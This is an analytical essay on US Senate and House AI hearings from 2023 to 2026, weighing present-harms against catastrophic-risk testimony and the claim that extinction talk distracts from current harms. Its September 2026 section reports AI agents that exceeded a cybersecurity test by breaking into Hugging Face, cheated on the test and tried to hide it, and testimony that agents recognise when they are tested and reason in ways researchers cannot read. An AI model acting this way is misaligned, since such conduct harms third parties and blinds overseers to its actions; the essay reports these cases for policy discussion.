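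Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked each witness whether there should be an agency to oversee AI. Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic and Marcus said "Absolutely." Montgomery said she "would have some nuances." When Graham pressed her, she said she didn't think a new agency was needed. Graham said he couldn't understand how anybody could think that about what might be the most transformative technology ever.

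Montgomery had little time to explain her opposition to a new AI agency, but her reasons were serious. She told Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that regulators already had powers in their own fields and that waiting for a new body could delay action on current risks. Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, raised an objection to Montgomery's approach that was harder to answer. The same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a rule based on uses has to cover a product whose uses nobody can list in advance.

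Booker later asked Montgomery whether she could imagine needing a specialised agency as well as existing regulators, and she said, "Oh, absolutely. Yes." So the disagreement was narrower than Graham's questions made it look. The news site The Decoder, however, overstated the agreement when it reported that all three witnesses advocated licences for riskier models. Asked whether these tools should require a licence, Montgomery said only, "some of them, potentially, yes."

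Marcus agreed with Altman that Congress should create an agency to regulate AI. When Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked what could go wrong, Altman said that regulation might slow American companies down or burden small ones. Marcus added the main danger, regulatory capture, in which the companies end up controlling their regulator and use the rules to keep out competitors. Hawley thought this usually happened to agencies and preferred to let people sue AI companies. Marcus didn't want to rule out lawsuits, but said they could take a decade or more. When Hawley asked whether he really thought the courts would be slower than Congress, Marcus said, "Yes, I do, in some ways." More than three years later, Congress had created neither the agency nor the right to sue.

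### Altman's worst fear

In the best-known exchange, Blumenthal read out a line Altman had once written, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind, which he called his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was. Altman talked about employment and said he was optimistic.

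After answering the jobs question, Marcus said he didn't think Altman's worst fear was employment. He said Altman had "never told us what his worst fear actually is" and that the committee ought to find out. Blumenthal turned back to Altman, who said his worst fears were that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

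This was unusual for a witness, and only someone who knew Altman's earlier writing was likely to do it. But it achieved less than the press coverage suggested. Raw Story's *OpenAI CEO reveals his biggest fear to Senate panel* treated Altman's reply as a revelation, though he hadn't mentioned extinction or described how the harm would happen. Blumenthal thanked him and moved on. Two weeks later Altman gave a much clearer answer by signing the one-sentence statement on extinction, which Russell, Bengio and Amodei also signed.

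### Did the senators defer to Altman?

All 13 senators who asked questions at the hearing questioned Altman, while ten questioned Marcus. Booker told Altman that he found his values "so compelling", and Blumenthal said he could tell that Altman cared "deeply and intensely". Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules they were discussing. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. TechCrunch described the exchange as a senator being so charmed by a chief executive that he asked him to pick his own regulators.

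Marcus, a leading critic of OpenAI, vouched for Altman at the hearing. He told the committee that he had rarely sat so close to Altman, and that Altman's sincerity about the dangers of AI was obvious in person.

No witness was a scholar of civil rights or privacy law, though some questions called for one. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman what should happen if police sought a warrant because an AI system had predicted that somebody would commit a crime. Altman said people shouldn't be prosecuted on the output of an AI system. Ferguson had studied such questions for years. When Ossoff then asked what a national privacy law should contain, Altman said the subject was far outside his expertise.

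Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, asked Altman and Montgomery, but not Marcus, about fairness to people who speak languages other than English. In his final remarks, Booker mentioned algorithmic bias and advertisers who left out some neighbourhoods. Altman replied by describing the businesses people were building on OpenAI's models.

Senators asked Marcus how to set up an international body and what a licensing system should look like, and he warned them several times that he wasn't an expert on such things. Other groups could only send documents. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, led by Hickok and Rotenberg, submitted a report that takes up more than 1,200 pages of the hearing record, and the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, sent a memorandum. Nobody mentioned either group at the hearing.

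Without Marcus, the senators would have heard two companies ask for regulation and disagree about its form. He told them that OpenAI hadn't disclosed what it trained GPT-4 on, and that outsiders couldn't properly test the model without that information. He corrected Hawley's description of the pause letter. Blumenthal credited him with raising the danger of monopoly, and Durbin based his questions about an international regulator on Marcus's suggestion of a body like CERN, the physics laboratory that many countries run together.

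The evidence suggests that Marcus changed individual answers more than the subject of the hearing. Altman proposed licensing in his opening statement, before Marcus spoke, and most senators came with their own topics, such as elections, music and local news. Marcus had more influence on the press. Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing* (2023) put his warning in its first sentence, and TIME published his opening remarks as an article. But *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023) was mainly about Altman, as was the opening of a commentary the next day from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

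Marcus soon made part of the critics' case himself, writing in *Two models of AI oversight* that governments needed "scientists, ethicists, and representatives of civil society" in the room when they met technology executives. He still thought Altman was at least partly sincere, but said it didn't matter, because Microsoft could reportedly use OpenAI's models as it pleased. The subcommittee kept much the same arrangement in September, hearing Hartzog with executives from Nvidia and Microsoft, though Hartzog brought the privacy expertise the May panel had lacked.

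### What Marcus has said since

Marcus stopped defending Altman. According to the headline of his August 2024 Guardian article, people should be "very afraid" of Altman's growing power. Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025. A week later, on the second anniversary of the 2023 hearing, Marcus (2025) accused him in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* of trying to block the regulation that Altman had once asked for. "I believed him at the time, but I probably shouldn't have," he wrote. He also now thought it was misleading for Altman to tell Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI without mentioning an indirect stake.

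Marcus later concluded that almost nothing discussed at the hearing had happened. There was no national or international AI agency. Congress had passed no meaningful law and was trying to stop the states from passing their own. He thought AI-driven discrimination in hiring was probably much more common than before, though he gave no figures.

Marcus was right about the laws, but his proposals survived. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley included licensing by an independent body in their September 2023 framework, and by 2026 bills in Congress contained parts of what he had asked for. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill under which a Commerce Department official would license independent organisations to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development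 if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That is a smaller body than Marcus wanted, and it is hard to see how the power to suspend development would apply to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

In August 2026, the Trump administration also introduced a security review of advanced models before their release, but it was voluntary. The Straits Times reported that the review's scope was unclear and that people in the industry doubted it would have much force.

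Marcus still wants an agency. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Marcus (2026) opposed it in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* because he thought it went too far. He accepted that the country might need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, longer than the one he had declined to take literally in 2023. Later that month Altman and other executives signed a voluntary accord with Trump that relies largely on internal and external auditors. That day Marcus told PBS News that self-regulation was "not enough".

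## Panels that seated both groups together

Marcus worried about bad products and also wanted an agency strong enough to restrain far more capable ones. Some researchers go further and argue that the same failures produce both present and catastrophic harms, and that the same laws would reduce both. On this complementary view, testimony about biased software and testimony about loss of control should strengthen each other. Hearings offer a way to check this, especially those with a *mixed panel*, which seats at least one present-harms witness and one catastrophic-risk witness.

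### Why the two warnings might support each other

Suppose a lender's software refuses people who would have repaid, and an AI company's agent breaks into another firm's computers. In both cases outsiders can't see how the system works, and its own engineers may not fully understand it. The company may suffer little from the mistake, and may have hurried because a competitor was close behind. If those are the causes, outside audits, a duty to report incidents and liability for damage should help with both.

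Each group can also supply evidence the other lacks. Present-harms witnesses can show that companies have ignored faults in products already on sale, which is a reason not to trust them with more dangerous ones. Catastrophic-risk witnesses can explain why Congress shouldn't wait for the next fault to appear.

Counting both kinds of harm can change whether a law looks worthwhile. Suppose audits would cost $1 billion a year and prevent $700 million of discrimination and $600 million of damage by runaway agents. A senator should vote for them only if she counts both benefits. Neither kind of witness has to accept the other's forecast. But the same audits must prevent both harms, because two separate billion-dollar audits would each cost more than the damage they prevent.

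### March 2023: three witnesses and a boycott

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held a hearing on AI's risks and opportunities on 8 March 2023, two months before Altman and Marcus testified before another Senate panel. The committee's printed record lists three witnesses. The only academic was Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer science professor at Brown University who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The other two were Alexandra Reeve Givens, who led the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and Jason Matheny, who led RAND, a policy research institute.

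| Witness | Main harm in the opening statement | Reference to the other concern | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Givens | Unfair refusals of jobs, housing, loans and benefits | None | Guidance for businesses and agencies; documented risk assessments; rules for government purchases |
| Venkatasubramanian | Errors and bias in decisions that affect people's rights and opportunities | A future in which people are "at the mercy of technology" | Laws requiring tests, human supervision and independent scrutiny |
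| Matheny | New cyber weapons, disinformation and biological weapons | Civil liberties, as one factor in designing regulation | Safety standards, tracking of powerful computing hardware, more biodefence |

Givens described a Michigan system that wrongly classified up to 40,000 people's unemployment claims as fraudulent. People already short of money had their wages and bank accounts seized, and some went bankrupt. Matheny worried that AI would let many more people carry out cyberattacks that only governments could manage at the time, and help hostile states design pathogens.

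The senators mostly asked Givens and Venkatasubramanian about bias, and Matheny about security. When Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, asked Venkatasubramanian about using AI against cyberattacks, he passed the question to Matheny. The witnesses therefore rarely had to respond to each other, so their lack of open conflict is only weak evidence that they agreed.

Their answers on government purchasing are better evidence. Venkatasubramanian wanted agencies to consult the people a system would affect and, before buying it, to demand proof that it worked for the specific task and that the vendor had reduced unequal results. Matheny wanted agencies to buy only systems that met safety and reliability standards, and to have outside auditors check them. One contract could include all these conditions, and a vendor that met them for the government might well sell the same improved product to other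 customers.

There was more disagreement about transparency. Matheny urged caution about publishing language models that people could misuse. Blumenthal, who also sat on this committee, replied that publishing them was one way to achieve transparency. Nobody pursued the question then, but Amodei, Bengio and LeCun addressed it in testimony later that year.

Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the hearing, ended by asking all three witnesses about AI with human-like general abilities. Givens wouldn't predict when it might arrive, but said it would raise many existing problems, "simply supercharged". Venkatasubramanian said that it "does not keep me up at night", and that he worried about people going to jail because of a software error. He expected more powerful systems to cause the same harms as existing ones, so rules written for present harms would adjust as the technology improved.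 Matheny said he didn't know how near such AI was, but that outside audits and control of the computing hardware supply chain were worth having either way.

Venkatasubramanian and Matheny both supported independent checks, but for different reasons, which affect what a law would cover. Venkatasubramanian's rules applied to systems that meaningfully affected people's rights, opportunities or access to services, so a model still being tested in a laboratory might not qualify, however dangerous it was. Matheny's hardware controls would miss a program like Michigan's, which probably needed no unusual computing power.

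Republicans boycotted the questioning because of a dispute over a witness. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, standing in as ranking member, had asked for Jordan Peterson, a psychologist and emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, to testify by video. Peters said the request had arrived at 8 p.m. on the Friday before a Wednesday hearing, after a month's notice. He said every witness had to appear in person and do a staff interview, and offered to hear Peterson later. Johnson called this a pretext and said no Republicans would attend.

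Before the witnesses spoke, Johnson read parts of Peterson's statement aloud. Peterson warned that AI systems would soon be much smarter, and that combining them with surveillance prepared the way for "a tyranny so comprehensive that we can barely imagine it". He wanted to ban surveillance cameras and to stop machines from ticketing or punishing people. His statement linked fears of more capable AI and of surveillance more directly than any of the three statements the committee heard in person.

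### November 2023: Vallor on extinction and self-government

Peters held a hearing on the philosophy of AI on 8 November 2023. In his *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery* (2023), he named risks to democracy, civil liberties and "even our human agency". The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *The Philosophy of AI* (2023) lists as witnesses Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT; Margaret Hu, a law professor at William & Mary; and Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh.

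All three held university posts, which was rare at an AI hearing. None of them testified mainly about catastrophic risk, so the panel was not strictly mixed. The hearing still helps test the complementary view, because Vallor replied at length to claims that AI could cause human extinction.

| Witness | Main harm | Reference to the other concern | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallor | Unjust automated decisions, and weakened confidence in democratic self-government | Calls many extinction claims exaggerated | Impact assessments, outside audits, liability and redress |
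| Acemoglu | Threats to prosperity, social cohesion and democracy | Lists national security among the major risks | Early government regulation |
| Hu | AI taking over the role of law | Her warning doesn't separate present from future | Law that governs AI |

The summary in Acemoglu (2023), *Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Testimony*, attributes the risks partly to rising inequality. Hu told senators that "either the law governs AI or AI governs the law" (William & Mary, 2023, *W&M professor Margaret Hu serves as expert witness on AI*). The witnesses urged Congress to regulate AI sooner than it had regulated earlier technologies (Adkins, 2023, *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*).

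Vallor (2023), in *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor*, called many claims about human destruction by AI "wildly exaggerated and scientifically unsound". She thought people did serious harm when they used such claims to draw attention away from climate change and nuclear weapons. She also objected to Bengio's definition of a superhuman system as one that outperforms people at a vast array of tasks, because she thought it treated people as mere completers of tasks and left out conscience, love and responsibility. That is a fair complaint about the word "superhuman", but it doesn't answer Bengio's warning. A system that hacked and deceived better than people would still be dangerous if it lacked a conscience, and perhaps more so.

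Vallor then declined to press her case against the "doomers". She said AI might weaken people's ability to manage climate, nuclear and biological dangers even if it couldn't kill everyone by itself. If it was a grave threat, she argued, the worst response would be to believe that nobody could govern it. She also rejected LeCun's reassurance that current AI posed no grave threat. Much like Matheny in March, she recommended action that made sense whichever forecast was right.

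Vallor used the history of steamboats to answer companies that said AI was too new to regulate. In the 19th century, steamboat boilers exploded in ways that even experts often couldn't predict or explain. Congress began regulating them in 1838 without waiting for the science, revised the rules when they failed, and over decades helped build a culture of marine safety.

The steamboat example also shows where Vallor's approach differs from Russell's and Bengio's. After a boiler explosion killed passengers, Congress could still write a better law. Bengio had warned in July that people might get only a few chances with a superhuman system, so rules that improve through failure could come too late. Vallor's method is enough unless he is right about the danger, in which case it needs strict limits on the most capable systems from the beginning.

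Her three remedies, developed with input from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, overlapped with what catastrophic-risk witnesses wanted. She asked for assessments of a system's effect on fundamental rights before its use, most urgently in government. She cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an automated system harmed thousands of innocent families and the government resigned. She also wanted independent auditors to keep checking high-risk systems after release, because a change in their surroundings could alter their results. Her third remedy was to make it easier for people to challenge decisions and win compensation, since the worst-affected people often couldn't afford to sue.

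### September 2024: insiders from both groups

The Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley heard four people with experience inside AI companies on 17 September 2024. In Hendrix's transcript, this is the most clearly mixed of the three panels. Toner, the former OpenAI board member at Georgetown, and William Saunders, who had worked on controlling advanced AI at OpenAI, warned mainly about future systems. Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist who had worked on AI ethics at Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Facebook and Meta, concentrated on existing systems. Harris taught and did research at Berkeley, so he counts as an academic witness.

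| Witness | Main harm in the opening statement | Reference to the other concern | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner | Firms racing to build human-level AI, which might cause extinction | Her proposals would also help with "AI harms we're already seeing" | Transparency, outside audits, clearer liability, whistleblower protection |
| Saunders | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems nobody can control | Different worries, but "common ground" on solutions | Outside testing before and after release; an oversight body; whistleblower protection |
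| Harris | Election fakes, sexual schemes targeting children, biased decisions | None | Liability; hard-to-remove marks on AI-generated content |
| Mitchell | Harm from data and systems that developers don't properly examine | None | Research funding, documentation and disclosure, whistleblower support |

The witnesses agreed most closely about what happens inside companies. Saunders said that OpenAI often announced a release date to customers and then fitted the safety work into the time left. Toner said that Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Harris recalled someone at Facebook who avoided teams like his because preventing a problem left nothing to show in a performance review. Mitchell said much the same about promotions, and added that companies usually left their ethics staff out of important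 decisions.

Mitchell and Saunders had worked at different companies on different problems, and both described release schedules taking priority over safety work. This is good evidence that the problems share a cause. It would be stronger if Blumenthal and Hawley, who had chosen four witnesses likely to criticise the industry, had also heard from satisfied employees.

Whistleblower protection was the remedy that needed the least adjustment to serve both groups, because a law protecting people who reported serious risks to the public would help someone worried about biased data as much as someone worried about biological weapons. Toner said that existing laws might not cover employees who reported dangerous but legal practices. Saunders said that OpenAI had told departing staff they would lose their equity unless they promised not to criticise the company. Mitchell described a potential whistleblower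 as alone against a company's lawyers.

Blumenthal closed by asking the witnesses when AI would match human intelligence. Saunders said there was at least a 10 per cent chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years. Harris thought the date might not matter much. He had attended conferences held by Russell's Berkeley laboratory, where many of the researchers were trying to prevent extinction, and as a sociologist he had found it hard to decide whether he agreed with them. But he found "almost no disagreement" on policy. Both sides wanted liability, licensing and registration, and many of the researchers also cared about tracing deepfakes.

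Of the witnesses at these hearings, Harris most directly supported the complementary view. He supported the researchers' policies without sharing their forecast, which is possible according to that view. But he was reporting conversations at friendly conferences, and people who agree on a list of headings can still disagree about the details.

Mitchell was more sceptical. She didn't know what human-level intelligence in a machine would mean, and thought the goal might be a mistake. She preferred systems built for specific tasks, which developers could test thoroughly and keep within limits. This approach would address some of Russell's worries, because a system confined to one job has fewer ways to escape control, but it would conflict with the business plans of the companies that Toner and Saunders wanted regulated.

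Saunders supported testing advanced models and adding requirements only once they showed dangerous abilities. Software that screened tenants would never reach such a threshold, however biased it was. Mitchell wanted the government to set broad goals, including fairness, privacy, security and safety, and require developers to show they had met them. She warned against rules about the details of development. A ban on software that infers gender, for instance, might stop a company from checking whether its product discriminated against women. Her approach would cover more of both groups' concerns, but regulators would have to decide what counted as proof for each goal.

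The sharpest exchange was between the two present-harms witnesses, Mitchell and Harris. Mitchell worked at Hugging Face but testified in a personal capacity. Harris criticised the company for still hosting versions of an image model trained on illegal material. Mitchell said she hadn't known this and wanted to follow it up. She supported degrees of openness, with checks on who could download riskier models, while Harris wanted any AI law to make no exemptions for published models.

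### September 2026: from forecast to incident

Two years later, the witnesses on loss of control had an incident to discuss, in which Hugging Face was the victim. On 30 September 2026, Hawley's Homeland Security subcommittee heard from Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Kokotajlo, Ohm, and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a firm that protects industrial computer systems. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation.

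In July, while OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills, some of its agents went beyond the test and broke into Hugging Face. Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that some 1,200 joined a shared message board, and that about 700 took part in the breach (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it, and that the breach was "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

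This was a new kind of evidence for the catastrophic-risk case. In 2023 Russell had used the analogy of King Midas, and Bengio that of a contractor who exploits loopholes. Painter could report numbers, as Buolamwini had done with her audits. The incident also made it harder to argue, as Venkatasubramanian had, that new systems would only cause the old harms. A biased hiring tool does its assigned job badly, whereas these agents succeeded at something outside their assignment.

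The warnings about larger disasters remained forecasts. Kokotajlo told senators that companies that automated their own AI research might run swarms hundreds of times larger, and guessed that this automation had about an even chance of happening by the end of 2028. He feared that people might not notice misbehaviour by more capable systems until it was too late. The agents' attempts in July to hide their cheating support that fear. But they were taking a test of hacking ability, so their behaviour may be weaker evidence about agents doing ordinary office work.

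Hobbhahn called recent incidents "our warning shots". Gaudette described a more familiar danger, a person misusing AI. In Gaudette's example, an attacker used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, but failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

### Ohm on who should pay

A lawsuit needs a victim, damage and somebody to blame. When Russell testified in 2023, nobody had suffered the harm he feared, so there was nothing to sue over. That had changed by September 2026. The day before the hearing, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the breach, asking a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. The company said the claim had no merit.

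Ohm thought existing law already offered some answers, including state negligence and product liability law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair or deceptive practices, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Criminal law was harder to apply, because hacking charges can require proof of intent, a test written for human offenders. If an agent breaks into a computer and nobody at the company intended it, prosecutors may have no one to charge.

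He therefore asked Congress to consider *strict liability*, under which a company pays for damage even if it was careful. He proposed it for cases where agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The proposal might not have covered the July breach, which involved a company's computers, so a victim like Hugging Face would probably still have to show negligence or use another existing law. Hawley, who was preparing his own liability bill, wanted to hold AI developers to the same standard as makers of other faulty products.

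Ohm's testimony complemented that of the loss-of-control witnesses. Painter explained what the agents had done, and Ohm explained why the law might struggle to assign responsibility for it. Ohm's argument didn't depend on any forecast about superhuman AI.

### Whether one audit can do both jobs

Kokotajlo's testimony casts doubt on the hope that the same audits would catch both bias and loss of control. Buolamwini could audit face-analysis products from outside. Kokotajlo said that agents increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so good behaviour in a test may predict little about behaviour elsewhere. He added that the agents in the July breach had apparently scored reasonably well on alignment tests.

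Hobbhahn wanted evaluators to work inside companies throughout development and companies to preserve people's ability to read a model's reasoning. Ruben Gallego, the Arizona Democrat, asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in ways people couldn't clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said. He said one OpenAI model had already reasoned in text that researchers couldn't fully understand, and that he knew of no reliable technical fix.

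Venkatasubramanian had complained in 2023 that nobody knew how such systems reached their results, so both groups are concerned about opacity, but they need different kinds of audit. An auditor checking a lender needs the results for each group of applicants, and can find discrimination without understanding the model. An auditor checking an agent may need access to its reasoning and a record of everything it did. A law that required "audits" without specifying what they must cover could meet only one of these needs.

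Incident reports have a similar limit. Painter wanted companies and the government to tell the public more about unwanted agent behaviour, and several senators agreed, as Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*. A company can report a break-in as a single event, but discrimination often appears only as a pattern across thousands of decisions. Givens had also told senators that people often don't know software has assessed them. A reporting law would also have to require regular statistics to catch discrimination of this kind.

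Liability is the most adaptable of the three, although it can't compensate anyone for extinction, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company responsible. Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic spent about half their computing power on AI research, and suggested that the government reduce that share to perhaps 10 per cent to slow the automation of research. Liability and audits wouldn't bring about that cut. None of the present-harms witnesses on the earlier panels had asked for anything similar.

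### The missing civil rights scholar

No civil rights scholar sat on the September 2026 panel. The hearing's subject, attacks by AI agents, is enough to explain this, and one hearing can't show that loss of control had displaced civil rights as a topic. But if the two concerns complement each other, a civil rights scholar would have been useful, and on liability that seems right.

Civil rights lawyers have long dealt with harm that nobody intended. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that a hiring practice can break federal employment law because of its effects, even without intent to discriminate. Courts have since had to decide what statistics prove such an effect and when a business reason excuses it. This is civil law, so it wouldn't solve Ohm's difficulty with criminal intent. But Hawley was mainly asking who should pay for damage a company hadn't planned, and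 a scholar of that history could have told him which rules had worked.

At the hearing, Blumenthal promoted a separate bill that brought the two concerns closer together than the panel did. The bill, which Hawley had introduced and Blumenthal co-sponsored, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for the risk of "adverse AI incidents", which could include loss of control and "a significant erosion of civil liberties". The programme would cover advanced systems, so it would probably exclude a fraud detector like Michigan's.

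## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings have argued since the spring of 2023 that the warnings draw attention away from people harmed by existing software. The September 2026 panel, which included no civil rights scholar, fits their argument. Researchers who fear a catastrophe complain in turn that a Congress busy with familiar harms will be unprepared for one it can't undo. Both sides make claims about how legislators spend their time, which few people have tried to measure.

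### The charge

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Public attention and legislators' time are limited, so one subject's gain is another's loss.
2. Extinction is a more gripping subject than a refused loan or a mistaken police match.
3. AI companies benefit from the subject, because it makes their products sound powerful and puts the danger in the future.
4. Legislators therefore spend their time on extinction, and people harmed today wait longer for protection.

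The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) published an early version of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, three days after the pause letter of March 2023. It came in a reply to the letter by Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of ever larger language models. Mitchell testified to the Senate in 2024. They agreed with parts of the letter, such as its call for ways to mark synthetic media. But they wrote that "it is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", and said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data and the concentration of power in a few hands.

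They also objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts blame from companies to machines. This objection would hold even if Congress had unlimited time, because legislators who blamed the machine might write the wrong law. The September 2026 hearing is some evidence against the objection, since Hawley and Ohm discussed how to hold companies responsible for what their agents had done.

That June the journal Nature ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) quotes it to disagree with it. The editors compared extinction warnings to a magician's "sleight of hand", and said the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged investment and weakened the case for regulation. Their complaint most directly relevant to who gets to testify at a hearing was that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated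 the discussion and shut out other people.

Others said more explicitly that talk of extinction distracts governments. The day before Altman and Marcus testified, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two Oxford professors, urged people to focus on today's problems instead of "sci-fi". Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, told Popular Science, in *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, that extinction talk distracted "the public and regulators". Those are two separate claims, and we may not learn much about regulators from evidence about the public.

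### How well the steps hold up

Talk of extinction does seem to grip members of Congress. At a House hearing on competition with China in June 2025, the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* to show what a rogue AI might be like. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said he suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

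Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that extinction warnings haven't produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of the researchers work for groups that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they had a practical reason to find out what works.

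AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes a historical version of the charge. It claims that "AI risks" meant proven risks to policymakers until 2023, when leaders such as Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, began to speak of extinction. The vocabulary did change, but less abruptly than this suggests. The Obama White House's 2016 report on AI had already discussed fears of superintelligent machines, and concluded that they should have little effect on current policy. Policymakers can also add extinction to the risks they consider without dropping the others.

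In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined each premise of the argument that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, and found most of it unsupported. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the group isn't neutral. They accept that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT explains both the funding and the fear of extinction. They point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

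These examples show that politicians kept working on present harms, but not whether they would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Neither Newsom nor Biden set the agenda of a congressional committee. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs exist. Cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data, for instance, may do little to prevent an AI takeover, so a regulator with one budget might have to choose between the two.

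### The opposite charge

Price, a Cambridge philosopher, accused Nature of ignoring the basic safety rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman questioned afterwards estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

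Price suggests that a technology that could kill everybody should be at least as safe as commercial flying, which has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights. Even a one-in-10-million chance of killing all eight billion people would mean an average loss of 800 lives. Critics who want to set extinction aside would need to be extremely confident that it won't happen, and he doubts that they have good reason to be.

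One objection is that anyone could then block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price replies that the estimates for AI are far from tiny. In a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, for example, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI reached human level. These estimates are opinions, not measured frequencies, but some of the estimates for the shuttle were opinions too.

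Price gives a good reason not to ignore extinction, but a committee chair also has to decide how many days to spend on it. That depends on how much a hearing could reduce the risk, which nobody knows. If one more hearing on loss of control cut the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average. If it cut the chance by one in a trillion, it would save less than a hundredth of a life, and a hearing that led to better rules for police face searches would probably do more good.

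In August 2026, House Democrats used similar reasoning in their letter asking for public hearings on the agent incidents. They called the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine" and urged Congress to act before one leads to "a much larger catastrophe", according to the text released by Rep. Casar's office.

It's hard to blame present-harms witnesses for Congress's lack of preparation. The House heard Buolamwini in 2019, and seven years later there was still no federal law on police use of face recognition. Her testimony may have taken up a few mornings of hearings, but it didn't lead to a long legislative effort that left Congress no time for other issues.

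### Whether the two have to compete

Some scholars think the quarrel is a mistake. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher argued in 2023 that people should separate disputes about how likely and how bad particular risks are from disputes about the politics of who gets attention. They worried that the fight could leave both short-term and long-term risks unmanaged. Price cites them in arguing that scarce money would be a reason to plan for both kinds of risk together, because specialists who ignore each other waste it.

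The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an *accumulative* one. In the second kind, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption could build up and weaken society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that existing systems can make other existential risks worse, but it does not estimate how likely this is, leaving that to later research.

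If Kasirzadeh is right, a hearing on mass surveillance is also a hearing on catastrophic risk. That helps witnesses who testify about large, political present harms, such as Garvie on cameras that track a whole city. It does much less for a job applicant whom biased software turned down. A committee that cared about present harms only as steps towards collapse would have little reason to hear about one lost job, even though the applicant's complaint deserves attention.

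People who agree that the two concerns overlap still disagree about priorities. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that work on present harms would also guard against extinction, so governments needn't make extinction a global priority. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan agree that solving current problems could help prevent extinction, but they want people to discuss both. A committee chair who accepted the overlap could justify a hearing on either present harms or extinction.

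### What the survey experiments found

The most direct test of this charge is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

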